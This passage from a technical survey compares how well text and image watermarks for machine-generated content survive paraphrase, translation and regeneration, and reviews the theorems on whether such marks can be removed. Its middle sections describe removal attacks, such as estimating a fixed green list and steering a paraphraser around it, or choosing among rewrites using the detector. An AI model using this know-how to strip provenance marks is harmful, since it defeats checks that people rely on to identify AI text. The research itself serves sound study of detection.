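| Replacing words by synonyms | 5.46 | 0.510 | 0.90 | 30.9 |
| Unmarked text, for comparison | −0.52 | 0.501 | – | 1.4 |

Ng and colleagues report that Pegasus removed 23% of the Unigram watermarks and 14% of the SynthID-Text ones, much lower rates than these scores might suggest. But they counted a Unigram watermark as removed only if its z-score fell below 0, and a SynthID-Text watermark only if its average score fell below 0.5. Unmarked text scores around those levels, so even a completely erased watermark would often have counted as still present. The highest z-score of any Unigram text after Pegasus was 3.54, so a detector with the common threshold of 4 would have missed all 100 texts.

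Translation did less damage. Unigram's average z-score stayed well above 4 after translation. For SynthID-Text, judging by the unmarked texts, a threshold of about 0.522 would give 1% false positives. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and translation hardly changed the length of the texts, the detector would still catch about 60% to 70% of them.

*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of watermark, which Qwen3-14B adds by following an instruction in its prompt. The AUC was 0.93 to 0.98 after translation into French and back, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 after one paraphrase. A faithful translator has less freedom to change the wording than a paraphraser, so translating back into English probably restores many of the original words. These tests do not cover text left in French, which would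 share little more than names and numbers with the watermarked original, so a token-level detector would have almost nothing to count.

The row for swapped words comes closest to a test of desynchronisation in text, because swapping changes only the positions of words. Unigram, which ignores word order, lost little, while SynthID-Text lost about four fifths of its surplus over unmarked text. Lost context alone can therefore severely damage a watermark that depends on several preceding words, which gives the mechanism claim some support. However, the swaps differ from the rotation of a picture in that no single correction would undo them all.

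The paraphrases reduced quality less than the cruder changes did. Synonym replacement raised the number of grammar errors from about 3 to 31 per text, while texts from BART and Pegasus contained fewer errors than the originals and were slightly easier to read. Ng and colleagues conclude that removing a watermark always harms the text in some way. Their main evidence against the paraphrases is the fall in similarity, but any change of wording lowers that measure somewhat, even if a reader would find the new wording just as good.

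Pegasus may also have shortened the texts considerably, which would explain the very small number of errors and the unusually wide spread of its SynthID-Text scores. The BART model had been trained to summarise news. If these models shortened the texts, some of the fall in Unigram's z-score would reflect missing text, as it did with GPT-3.5, and a summary that omits half the content is not a fair paraphrase.

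### Old and small paraphrasers

DIPPER and GPT-3.5 date from early 2023, and BART, Pegasus and MarianMT are older. Recent studies often still use such programs. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, used DIPPER to compare the green-list watermark with their own signature, which they planted in a model's internal activity. Their signature withstood the rewording better. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes a test with up to nine successive rewrites, all by models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B is the newest paraphraser in the experiments described here and is also small. All of these models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

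A stronger paraphraser would not necessarily remove more of the watermark. The detector's score depends on which words and phrases survive, and even a poor paraphraser can replace most of them. Pegasus nearly erased Unigram's signal, and the students, without any special tools, weakened watermarks more than GPT-3.5 did. Qwen3.5-9B left 25% of the learned green-list texts detectable at 200 tokens, about what the AUC values from 2023 would imply.

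A stronger model would mainly reduce the damage that paraphrasing does to the text. It can follow an instruction to avoid the original phrases while keeping the facts, tone and length, whereas an older program would summarise or make mistakes. The published detection rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a determined person with a current model. Tamim and Khan draw the same conclusion about their own small paraphraser.

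Some current models would also leave their own watermark. Anthropic points out that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chooses every word, and the same applies to a paraphrase. Paraphrasing a text with a watermarked commercial model therefore replaces one company's watermark with another's. Someone who wants no watermark can use an unwatermarked open-weight model, and the tests with Qwen show that a small one is enough to hide most short texts from detection.

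### A gradual loss that length can offset

StirMark 2.2 left no readable watermark in any of the 30 pictures in its first commercial test. Ordinary paraphrasing weakens token-level watermarks more gradually. Light rewording by DIPPER reduced Unigram's detections by about a tenth, and heavy rewording reduced them by more than a third. Detection of the learned green-list watermark fell from 83% to 25% after one rewrite and to 12% after three, still above the 1% that would mean complete removal.

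Detection therefore depends on the length of the text. If the scores follow the earlier conversion table, a detector that finds 25% of 200-token texts at 1% false positives would need about 950 tokens to find 90%. After three rewrites it would need about 2,000. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the same calculation gives about 600 and 1,000 tokens. These estimates are optimistic because some texts keep fewer phrases than average, and because the token counts apply to the paraphrased text, which is shorter than the original. Even so, a long report would often remain detectable after a single rewrite, while a product review or a short email usually would not.

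The contrast with images comes partly from scoring, because Petitcolas and Anderson required recovery of the exact message. A text watermark that must meet the same requirement can fail just as abruptly. The cryptographic watermark that Ng and colleagues tested hides a digital signature, and its detector accepts only a valid signature. Every change they tried, including swapping a few words, defeated it in 100% of cases.

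Attacks that exploit knowledge of a scheme can also make detection collapse suddenly. Because Unigram never changes its green list, Rastogi and Pruthi could estimate the list from a sample of marked text and make DIPPER avoid those words. Detection at 1% false positives fell to 3.2% with light rewording and 0.2% with heavy rewording, and most of the paraphrases still passed the usual test for preserved meaning. Xue and colleagues gave an attacker access to the detector and eight candidate rewrites to choose from. At 200 tokens, the detection rate fell to zero for the learned green-list watermark and 3% for OpenMark, compared with 25% and 32% after ordinary rewriting.

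## Text watermarks redesigned to survive paraphrase

Designers of image watermarks countered geometric attacks in three ways. They realigned the image before reading the mark, used features that rotation and scaling leave unchanged, and followed Cox's rule of marking the components that matter most to the viewer. Designers of text watermarks have since tried a version of each.

### Matching a text to a key sequence

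The key in Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme is a long sequence of entries, each of which assigns a random number to every token in the vocabulary. The model starts at a random point in the sequence and uses one entry for each token it generates, favouring tokens with high numbers much as Aaronson's scheme does.

Suppose the model used key entries 41 to 45 to generate "The committee reached a compromise", and an editor inserts "fair" before "compromise". A detector that matched words to entries in order would check "fair" against entry 45 and every later word against the wrong entry. The edit-distance detector can skip a word or an entry for a fixed penalty, so skipping "fair" realigns "compromise" with entry 45 and each later word with its own entry. The detector looks for the match with the lowest total penalty between the text and any stretch of the key. Searching so widely also turns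 up fairly good matches in unmarked text, so the detector repeats the search with random keys and reports how often they match as well as the real one.

Kuditipudi and colleagues made random edits to 35-token watermarked texts from two older models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B. With 40% to 50% of the tokens changed, a detector that uses edit distance would still catch at least half of the texts at a 1% false positive rate. A detector without edit distance did about as well when the edits only replaced tokens, but far worse when they inserted or deleted tokens. After translation into Russian and back, only the detector with edit distance still found the watermark in most texts.

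Realignment therefore works for a mark that depends on position, but it cannot restore replaced words. *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a small language model added this watermark to 128-token texts. After another model paraphrased the texts, detection at 1% false positives fell from 61% to 32% for this watermark and from 26% to 0.2% for an ordinary green-list mark.

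The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For substitutions alone, Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that the detector still succeeds after the vast majority of tokens are replaced, if the text is long enough and the model had other plausible choices for the remaining words. When insertions and deletions are also allowed, the share of edits their proof covers shrinks as the matched passages get longer. With the constants in their formula, the proof covers less than one edit per thousand tokens, even for the most unpredictable text. They say the analysis is not tight.

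The scheme also limits variety, because the starting point in the key determines the response to a given prompt. A key of 256 entries, the length used in most of the experiments, allows at most 256 different responses, and repeats become likely after about 16. A longer key allows more responses but makes the search slower.

### Codes that look random

Christ and Gunn (2024) avoid this limit in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* by generating a fresh key sequence for every response. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can still read it after some symbols have changed. Ordinary codes have patterns that would show up in the text. A pseudorandom code uses sequences, called codewords, that look random to anyone without the key. The software uses a codeword in place of the model's usual randomness, and the detector checks whether the text resembles any codeword.

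In their main construction, the key lists many small groups of positions. The number of 1s in a group is nearly always even in a codeword, but even only half the time in unrelated text. The detector counts the even groups, so it also adds up many weak votes. If each group has three positions and an editor flips 20% of the bits at random, about 61% of the groups are still even. With ten positions per group, only 50.3% are, and the detector would need about 440,000 groups for a z-score of 4. Small groups make the code robust, but outsiders can find them by trial and error, so group size has to increase slowly with the length of the codeword.

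The language model also introduces errors when it generates the text. *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calculates how often a generated bit matches the corresponding bit of the codeword. They always match when the model assigns equal probability to 0 and 1, but only 52% of the time when it assigns one value a probability of 98%.

Christ and Gunn prove that their watermark tolerates random substitutions of any fixed share of bits below one half. For texts with few repeated words, it also tolerates random deletions of any fixed share below 100%. If each token stands for one random bit, replacing a token flips its bit half the time, so replacing 90% of the tokens would flip about 45% of the bits, which is still below the substitution limit. But the proof assumes that changes fall on each position independently and does not cover insertions,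 while paraphrasers replace whole phrases, add words and move clauses. Chao and colleagues point out that the watermark depends on fixed token positions, which makes it vulnerable to deletions in practice. Chao and colleagues' own code computes each codeword from the words just before it, so it does not need to count positions, but it still depends on those words surviving.

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, handle insertions and deletions by having each symbol represent a position in a hidden codeword. Roughly, the symbols in the text give the positions that contain a 1, and the detector rebuilds the codeword from them. Inserting a symbol adds at most one wrong position, deleting one removes at most one correct position, and neither edit changes the other positions.

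Golowich and Moitra give the first proof that a watermark can withstand a constant fraction of substitutions, insertions and deletions together, even if an adversary chooses them. Their summary of the theorem doesn't specify a percentage. The theorem also requires a large vocabulary and text whose unpredictability is a fixed share of the maximum, which is reached when all words are equally likely. Work on codes that tolerate such edits continues, for example in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026).

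None of these guarantees reliably covers a full paraphrase. For example, rewording a five-word sentence as "The members met halfway" took four edits. Golowich and Moitra say they have "honest" or "lazy" editors in mind, such as someone polishing a news article or a student with an essay due in an hour.

### One green list for every position

Unigram makes alignment unnecessary. It splits the vocabulary once, for instance into two halves, and raises the scores of one half, the green words, at every step in every text. The detector checks whether green words make up noticeably more than half of the text. The detector ignores word order, so Unigram is the closest text equivalent to the invariant features that image researchers looked for.

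A vote survives if its token survives. In the earlier example of a 200-token text that keeps 70% of its tokens, the z-score falls from 8.2 to 5.7, whereas it falls to 4.0 with h = 1 and to 1.4 with h = 4.

Unigram's single list is harder to keep secret, because an outsider who collects enough marked text can see which words are more common than usual. Finding the list takes about 50,000 tokens, by the same count that gave 2.5 billion for a context of one word. Rastogi and Pruthi's attack, which brought detection below 4%, relied on this weakness. Image templates had a similar problem, since attackers could use the same peaks as the detector to find what to erase.

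Christ and Gunn describe Unigram, which uses a fixed list, as more robust than the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues but worse for quality, because it favors the same words in everything the model writes. A fixed list can also be unfair to human writers, since someone whose subject has main terms that all happen to be green will score high in article after article.

The code of Golowich and Moitra can be seen as a way around this. It also ignores order, but it gives each text its own random-looking set of favoured symbols, which only the key holder can recognise.

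### What Cox's rule means for text

For text, Cox's rule suggests marking the meaning, since a paraphrase has to preserve it. But the meaning of a finished sentence can't be changed unnoticed, as a picture's large coefficients can when they change by 5%. A watermark can therefore use the meaning only during generation, before the content is fixed.

Xu and colleagues make the same point about marking finished text. If the marking program has to preserve the meaning, its signal must lie in wording or style, which another paraphrase can replace. In the extreme case, that paraphrase could happen to restore the original, unmarked text, where no detector could find a mark.

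Their own watermark still partly survives rewriting. They train two paraphrasing models to write slightly differently, one producing sentences that stand for 0 and the other sentences that stand for 1, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found 98% of the marked texts when they were unaltered, 67% after translation into Spanish and back, and 44% to 54% after paraphrase.

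They then trained on damaged examples, the method that had worked well for images, using texts with a tenth of the words randomly replaced. Detection rose to 78% after translation but fell to between 37% and 46% after paraphrase, although the AUC for paraphrase improved. The training helped with light changes but not with paraphrase at a strict threshold.

### Choosing sentences by meaning

SemStamp, by Abe Hou and colleagues, applies Cox's rule during generation. It marks whole sentences in the following way:

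1. The language model writes a candidate for the next sentence.
2. A second model, called an embedding model, turns the candidate into a list of several hundred numbers. These numbers act as coordinates, and sentences with similar meanings get nearby points.
3. The software checks which region of this space the point falls in. Random planes divide the space, so three planes, for example, can create eight regions.
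4. The key and the region of the previous sentence determine which regions are allowed. If the candidate is in one of them, the software keeps it. Otherwise it discards the candidate and asks for another.

If a quarter of the regions are allowed, the model needs about four attempts per sentence. The detector embeds every sentence, uses the previous sentence to work out which regions were allowed, and counts how many sentences fall in an allowed region. A paraphrase such as "The members met halfway" should lie close to the original, usually in the same region, even though almost all its words are new.

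The disadvantage is that a text has far fewer sentences than words. If a quarter of the regions are allowed, ten sentences that all fall in allowed regions give a z-score of 5.5. To keep false positives below 1%, the detector has to require seven of the ten, so it misses the watermark if paraphrasing moves more than three sentences out of the allowed regions. In a green-list text, changing a single word hardly affects the score.

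A paraphrase can also move a sentence into a different region if the original was close to a border. A later version, k-SemStamp, therefore groups sample sentences into clusters by meaning and uses the clusters as its regions. The provider has to prepare the clusters for each subject area.

### Split and merged sentences

Suppose a marked text contains "The committee reached a compromise after the chair threatened to resign", followed by "Nobody was happy". A paraphraser splits the first sentence in two and leaves the second alone. Each half means something different from the whole, so it may fall in a different region. The detector also now checks "Nobody was happy" against the regions allowed after the new sentence about the chair, so the result for this unchanged sentence becomes random. This desynchronisation occurs even though the design was meant to resist paraphrase.

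Such changes are common. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts, and the number of sentences changed in most of them. Their alternative no longer makes one sentence depend on another. The key is a secret sequence of bits, divided into blocks of eight, with one block for each sentence. To read the bits in a sentence, the software compares the sentence's embedding with eight secret directions, writing 1 for each direction it points along and 0 for each it points away from.

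At each step the model writes 64 candidates, and the software picks the one whose bits best match the block. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the best candidate would match at least seven of the eight bits nine times out of ten.

Li and colleagues' detector tries to undo the paraphraser's changes. It creates versions of the text that each have either one pair of neighbouring sentences joined or one sentence split at its midpoint. A ten-sentence text gives 20 versions, including the original. The detector then aligns each version with the key, using an edit distance that can skip whole blocks, and keeps the best score. This method adapts the alignment of Kuditipudi and colleagues to sentences.

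The table gives the percentage of OPT-1.3B texts that the detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate. Booksum is a collection of writing about books, and C4 is a collection of web pages.

| Paraphraser | SemStamp, Booksum | AliMark, Booksum | SemStamp, C4 | AliMark, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 100 | 84 | 99 |
| Pegasus | 66 | 94 | 47 | 70 |
| Parrot | 68 | 95 | 53 | 84 |
| DIPPER | 20 | 56 | 15 | 37 |
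| GPT-3.5 | 17 | 60 | 13 | 36 |

SemStamp did much worse against DIPPER and GPT-3.5, which rewrote whole passages, than against Pegasus and Parrot, which rewrote one sentence at a time and rarely changed the sentence boundaries. That alone doesn't prove that boundaries were the cause, since DIPPER and GPT-3.5 may also have changed the sentences more. But Li and colleagues also ran AliMark's detector without the joining and splitting step, and detection dropped substantially after DIPPER and GPT-3.5 but hardly changed after Pegasus and Parrot.

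Petitcolas and colleagues did not report an experiment like this for the Cox mark. Realigning a paraphrased text restored part of the signal, which supports the mechanism claim for watermarks on sentences. A detector can try all the likely sentence splits and merges because there are few of them, but it cannot guess every replaced word in front of a token. AliMark's detector still missed 40% to 64% of the texts after the stronger paraphrasers. It considers only one split or merge at a time, so better realignment might recover some of these texts. In others, the sentences have probably moved too far in meaning-space.

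### Marking words by their meaning

Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, return to marking individual tokens but replace the random green list with a score based on meaning. Their watermark uses one embedding for the three preceding tokens and another for each of the 32 most likely next tokens. It multiplies both by secret random matrices, which hides the embeddings from outsiders but roughly preserves which ones are close together. It then compares the directions of the two results, boosting tokens that align well with the context and penalizing tokens that point the opposite way. The detector recomputes these scores for the words in a text and adds them up.

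With a green list, replacing "compromise" with "agreement" makes the vote random. In this scheme, the two words have similar embeddings and therefore similar scores, so the replacement preserves part of the vote. Slightly rewording the context also changes the scores only slightly, whereas a hash function would produce an unrelated list.

Schäfer and colleagues compared this watermark with others on 200-token texts that Llama-3.2-3B generated and GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased or translated. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human-written English texts. Three of the schemes have not been described so far. MorphMark is a green-list mark that adapts its strength to the probability the model already gives green words. SIR and ATW derive their boosts from the meaning of the preceding text, but do not give similar words similar boosts.

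| Watermark | Unchanged | Paraphrased | Translated into German | Seconds to generate | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, h = 3 | 99.9 | 20.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 | −0.11 |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9 | 35.1 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 0.00 |
| MorphMark | 99.8 | 47.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 | −0.06 |
| k-SemStamp | 83.5 | 26.5 | 0.3 | 56.8 | +0.09 |
| Dual-embedding, weaker | 99.3 | 43.0 | 55.5 | 4.8 | −0.05 |
| Dual-embedding, stronger | 99.9 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 4.8 | −0.11 |
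| SIR | 98.7 | 73.3 | 32.1 | 7.2 | −0.26 |
| ATW | 100 | 71.3 | 2.0 | 10.2 | −0.05 |

The best watermarks based on meaning clearly beat the green list after paraphrase, but using meaning does not guarantee an advantage. SynthID-Text and MorphMark don't use meaning, yet SynthID-Text did better than k-SemStamp, and MorphMark did slightly better than the weaker dual-embedding mark.

Translation is a harsher test of Cox's rule, because it replaces every word and keeps the meaning. Token-level marks disappeared almost completely, as expected. But k-SemStamp's detector flagged only 0.3% of the German texts, which is below its intended false-positive rate. The mark depends on the coordinates that a particular embedding model computes, and that model's training evidently did not lead it to place German sentences near their English originals. A semantic watermark therefore survives a rewrite only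 if its embedding model places the new sentences near the old ones.

The dual-embedding mark uses a multilingual model for the context and was by far the most robust to translation, but this result depends heavily on the language model's word embeddings. When Schäfer and colleagues used the embeddings of two other models, Gemma-7B and Falcon-7B, detection in German was only 4% and 6%. It rose to about 50% when they substituted Llama's. They also set the thresholds on English texts, so the false positive rate for German writers is unknown.

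Schäfer and colleagues then tested the watermark without the context's meaning, without the word's meaning, and without either, using a threshold set on unmarked text from the same model. The detector found 35% of the paraphrases when the watermark used both meanings, 57% when it used only the context's, 12% when it used only the word's, and 20% when it used neither. This suggests that using context in a way that survives rewording helps more against paraphrase than giving similar words similar scores. It also suggests that changes to the context cause much of the lost detection for an ordinary green list with h = 3. But the context-only version also had a stronger mark before paraphrasing, and Schäfer and colleagues found that it did not keep a larger share of its signal. In German, the watermark needed both meanings, and detection fell from 44% to 4% or less when either was removed.

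Results for the same scheme can also differ widely between studies. Schäfer and colleagues found SIR's mark in 67% to 87% of texts paraphrased by DIPPER, depending on the settings. After the same paraphraser, Li and colleagues found it in none of their C4 texts from OPT-1.3B and in 0.6% of those from Qwen3-1.7B. Even the ordinary green list had an AUC of about 0.5 after every paraphraser they tested, much worse than Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues' comparison of AliMark with SemStamp is therefore more convincing than their comparison of AliMark with token-level marks.

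### What robustness costs

The preference scores in the table come from GPT-4o-mini, which compared marked and unmarked texts in pairs. A score of −0.26 means the unmarked text won 26 percentage points more often than the marked one. SIR was the most robust to paraphrase but also harmed the text most. Strengthening the dual-embedding mark raised detection after paraphrase from 43% to 63% but made its preference score more than twice as negative. ATW avoided most of this trade-off, but its detector took six seconds per text, over a hundred times as long as the dual-embedding detector.

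Schemes that choose among whole sentences harm quality less, because the language model wrote every sentence they keep. GPT-4o-mini slightly preferred k-SemStamp's texts to unmarked ones, and an automatic measure of fluency showed little difference between text with and without AliMark. But these schemes need more computing time. k-SemStamp took 15 times as long as generating without a watermark, and at 2% of sentence positions it stopped after 100 attempts and kept a sentence whether or not its region was allowed.

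AliMark's robustness depends on how many candidates the model generates for each sentence it keeps. At a 5% false positive rate, its detector found 67% of the Booksum texts paraphrased by GPT-3.5 with 64 candidates per sentence, but only 30% with eight. Generating the candidates in parallel shortens the wait, but with 64 candidates the provider still pays for 63 discarded sentences for every one that a reader sees.

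## Theorems and attacks that cover both media

Redesigned text watermarks survive paraphrase better than the original green list, but each improvement has reduced quality or secrecy or increased computing time. Perhaps an attacker who may change everything except what people value in the content can always remove a hidden mark, whatever the medium. If that were proved, image and text watermarks would fail for the same reason. Several arguments of this kind exist, and they differ mainly in whether the attacker has to preserve the content's meaning, its look or only its quality.

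### Rewriting from the meaning alone

The simplest argument starts from the assumptions that a watermark does not change what a text means and that a paraphraser can write a new text from the meaning alone. Such a paraphraser would be just as likely to produce any given output from a marked text as from an unmarked one with the same meaning. No detector, even one with the key, could then tell which of the two texts the paraphraser had started from.

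The assumption about the watermark suits marks added to finished text. Xu and colleagues, for example, train their marking program with a reward for staying close to the original meaning. But text marked during generation has no original whose meaning the mark could preserve. SemStamp accepts or rejects whole sentences according to their meaning, so it may replace "The committee reached a compromise" with "The committee postponed the vote". A faithful paraphrase of the second sentence preserves that meaning, and it also preserves the evidence of the watermark if the embedding model places it in the same region as the marked sentence.

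Real paraphrasers also read the marked wording and reuse some of it, rather than working from the meaning alone. They may not find an unmarked rewrite even if one exists. Suppose a text has ten sentences, each with four acceptable wordings, for about a million possible versions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags about 10,000 of them, averaged over all possible keys. A paraphraser that chose a version at random would escape detection 99 times out of 100. One that rewords only two sentences is more likely to be detected, because it leaves eight marked sentences in place and the flagged versions are concentrated among such texts.

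### A proof for faint image marks

In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a precise version of this argument for images, using pixel distance in place of meaning. They assume the watermarked image is within a distance Δ of the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, then uses a generative model to clean the image.

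The noise removes the mark. After it, deciding whether a picture was marked is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean Δ/σ, both with standard deviation 1. The generative model receives only the noisy picture, so it cannot bring the mark back. At a false positive rate f, every possible detector misses at least this share of the marked pictures:

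Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − Δ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If σ equals Δ, a detector with 1% false positives finds at most 9% of the marks. If σ is half of Δ, it finds at most 37%. When the attacker adds the noise to a compressed description of the picture instead of its pixels, Δ is multiplied by a factor that measures how strongly the description reflects the mark.

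If a mark consists of 1,000 changes of equal size, Δ is about 32 times a single change, so noise of this strength is about 32 times as large as the mark at each position. By the earlier formula, it would lower the score of a perfect Cox mark from 32 to about 1. Cox and colleagues were right that such noise spoils the picture, but they had no reason to expect that software would later be able to repair the picture.

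If the repair model fails to restore noisy unmarked pictures with probability δ, it fails on marked ones with probability at most about 2.7√δ when σ equals Δ. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on unmarked pictures could therefore rise to at most about 2.7% on marked ones.

Stronger marks require more noise to remove, and beyond some point the model can no longer recover the same picture. This fits the experiments, in which regeneration removed three faint marks almost completely but needed much more noise for StegaStamp. The proof does not cover Tree-Ring, because Tree-Ring changes the whole composition, which makes Δ very large. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend marks of that kind.

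The proof does not carry over to text, which has too little redundancy. A similar attack on text would blank out words at random and have a language model fill the gaps. Suppose the earlier 200-token text has a z-score of 8.2 and each vote depends on one word alone, as in Unigram. To lower the score to 1 even for a detector that knew which words were original, the attack could keep only about three of them. Although a noisy picture still shows a chapel, three words are too few to preserve an argument. A paraphraser has to read the whole text to keep its meaning, which is how watermarked phrases get into the paraphrase.

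### Text that resembles human writing

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, compare machine text with human text instead of marked text with unmarked text. They use the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text. Because a detector in effect flags a set of texts, its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Applying this limit at every threshold gives

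AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between two sources is 0.2, no detector can tell them apart with an AUC above 0.68. Catching 90% of machine-generated texts at a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. The theorem holds for any two sources, including a camera and an image generator.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect the distance to shrink as models learn to write more like people, and their estimates for four sizes of GPT-2 fit this. A smaller distance threatens detectors that rely on style. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of this type because of its low accuracy, according to the survey by Zhao and colleagues. But Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be close to 1 for watermarked text. Texts with very many green tokens are common in watermarked output and rare in human writing, so the distance is large for anyone with the key,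 however human the text sounds.

The result extends to watermarks through paraphrase. The chance that a detector flags a machine's rewording of a passage is at most the chance that it flags a human's, plus the total variation distance between the distributions of machine and human rewordings. If a paraphraser rewords exactly as people do, that distance is zero, so either the paraphraser removes the watermark or the detector also flags text that people have reworded.

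However, flagging those people may not be a mistake, because people who reword a marked text by hand also keep some marked phrases, as the graduate students did. If the comparison were instead with people who express the same ideas without having seen the marked text, the detector would rarely flag them, but TV would be large whenever the machine kept marked phrases. In both cases, the inequality doesn't determine how many phrases survive. When Sadasivan and colleagues reworded 300-token marked texts with DIPPER, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 80.7% after one rewording and below 20% after five.

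Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that detectors can examine more than one sample. If the two sources differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Suppose a feature occurs in 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human ones. A detector given one sentence has an AUC of at most 0.60, but with 100 independent sentences the limit rises to about 0.95. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both results. They are compatible because more samples increase the TV in the same bound.

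Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document are not independent and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays. The first objection is weaker for watermarks, because the key gives different contexts nearly independent green lists. The second applies fully, and for a paraphrased watermark it is a more general form of the earlier dispute about text length.

### A random walk among good answers

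A student with a marked essay does not need that essay in other words. A different essay that would earn the same grade is just as useful. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, build their theorem on this observation. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality, and they prove that strong watermarks are impossible under three assumptions:

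1. The attacker has a quality judge, which rates how well any answer responds to the prompt.
2. The attacker has a source of small random changes, for example a model that replaces a few words or repaints a small patch of a picture. Each change must have some minimum chance of leaving the quality at least as high as before.
3. The changes satisfy a mixing condition. A series of them can lead from any sufficiently good answer to any other without the quality dropping below the required level on the way, and the process does not run in a fixed cycle.

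The attacker takes a random walk from the marked answer, making one change at a time and keeping it only if the judge finds no loss of quality. Under the mixing condition, the probability of ending at a particular answer depends less and less on the starting point, just as repeated shuffling makes the order of a deck of cards independent of its original order. The key influenced only the starting point, since neither the judge nor the source of changes depends on it. After enough steps, the answer is therefore statistically independent of the key, which is the null hypothesis of the detector's test, so the detector flags the answer no more often than its false positive rate.

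In the basic version of the theorem, the attack's success rate is about (1 − f)/2, where f is the detector's false positive rate. For a detector with 10% false positives, that is 45%. The rate is halved because the mixing condition covers only answers of at least median quality, and half of the watermarked answers may start below that. If the condition also holds for weaker answers, the success rate approaches 1 − f. The attack needs more changes when the walk takes longer to mix or when the judge rejects a larger share of the changes.

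The proof does not depend on the medium, so it applies equally to images and text. This makes the theorem the best candidate for a common explanation of both kinds of failure. But its attack differs from StirMark, which keeps the same picture, and from paraphrase, which keeps the same meaning, because the walk may end at a different picture or argument. Someone who wants to steal a particular photograph has no use for an equally good photograph of something else, so the theorem is more relevant to marks that identify machine-made content than to the ownership marks of the 1990s.

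Paraphrasing can preserve a text's quality but change its meaning, even when the attacker intends to preserve both. Sadasivan and colleagues show a news passage about Ireland's under-19 women's football team that a language model reworded five times. By the third version, the team was from Northern Ireland and had beaten Spain and Scotland instead of Bulgaria and Greece. That version is no longer a paraphrase of the original, but it still reads smoothly, so a judge that checked only fluency might accept it.

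Zhang and colleagues defend the quality judge by arguing that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so even the watermarked model could serve as the judge. They defend the small changes by pointing out that watermarking itself requires many acceptable answers. A prompt with only one correct answer would prevent the walk, but it couldn't be watermarked either. This reply does not fully settle the mixing condition, because many good answers can exist without a path of small changes between them.

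### The same attack on text and pictures

To test the idea on text, Zhang and colleagues had Llama2-7B write 200-token continuations of news articles with three different watermarks. A smaller model altered the text, and other models judged its quality. They attacked images by repeatedly repainting small random squares. The table gives average detection results before and after the attack. GPT-4, which took no part in the text attacks, compared the final versions with the originals. A score of −1 means it always strongly preferred the original, and +1 means it always strongly preferred the altered version.

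| Watermark | Measure | Before | After | GPT-4 preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (text) | z-score | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram (text) | z-score | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| Key sequence of Kuditipudi and colleagues (text) | z-score | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Stable Signature (image) | p-value | 0.000006 | 0.059 | −0.09 |
| Invisible Watermark (image) | p-value | 0.000018 | 0.21 | −0.14 |

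The p-value is the probability that unmarked content would score at least as high. Invisible Watermark, the default watermark of the Stable Diffusion image generators, changes frequency coefficients, much as watermarks did in the 1990s.

The attack made all five marks hard to detect on average, but it did not erase them. If the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 1.63 means a detector with a 1% false positive rate still finds about a quarter of the texts. Zhang and colleagues aimed only for an average p-value above 0.05 and expected a longer walk to weaken the marks further. The green-list detector's score kept rising with length for untouched texts but levelled off for attacked ones, so longer texts did not help detection as they do after an ordinary paraphrase.

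A control experiment showed that the smaller model could not have done this alone. It wrote 40 continuations by itself, and GPT-4 judged the watermarked Llama texts much better every time. The attack therefore kept most of the stronger model's quality while removing most of its watermark.

The image results are less informative about how widely the theorem applies. Zhang and colleagues call them preliminary, partly because the repainting model was not much weaker than the watermarked generators. Both image watermarks also lie in fine detail, so a watermark such as Tree-Ring would be a harder test.

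### Slow mixing and unreliable judges

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the theorem's assumptions hold for real text. There are far too many possible texts to calculate the mixing time directly, so they took two answers to the same prompt, ran a random walk from one, and asked a language model which answer the altered text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could have done no better than chance.

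The tests used seven kinds of change, from replacing single words to rewriting whole documents, over 100 to 1,000 steps. Llama-3.1-70B identified the original text in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models identified it in the remaining 53, so every text could still be traced to its origin after hundreds of changes.

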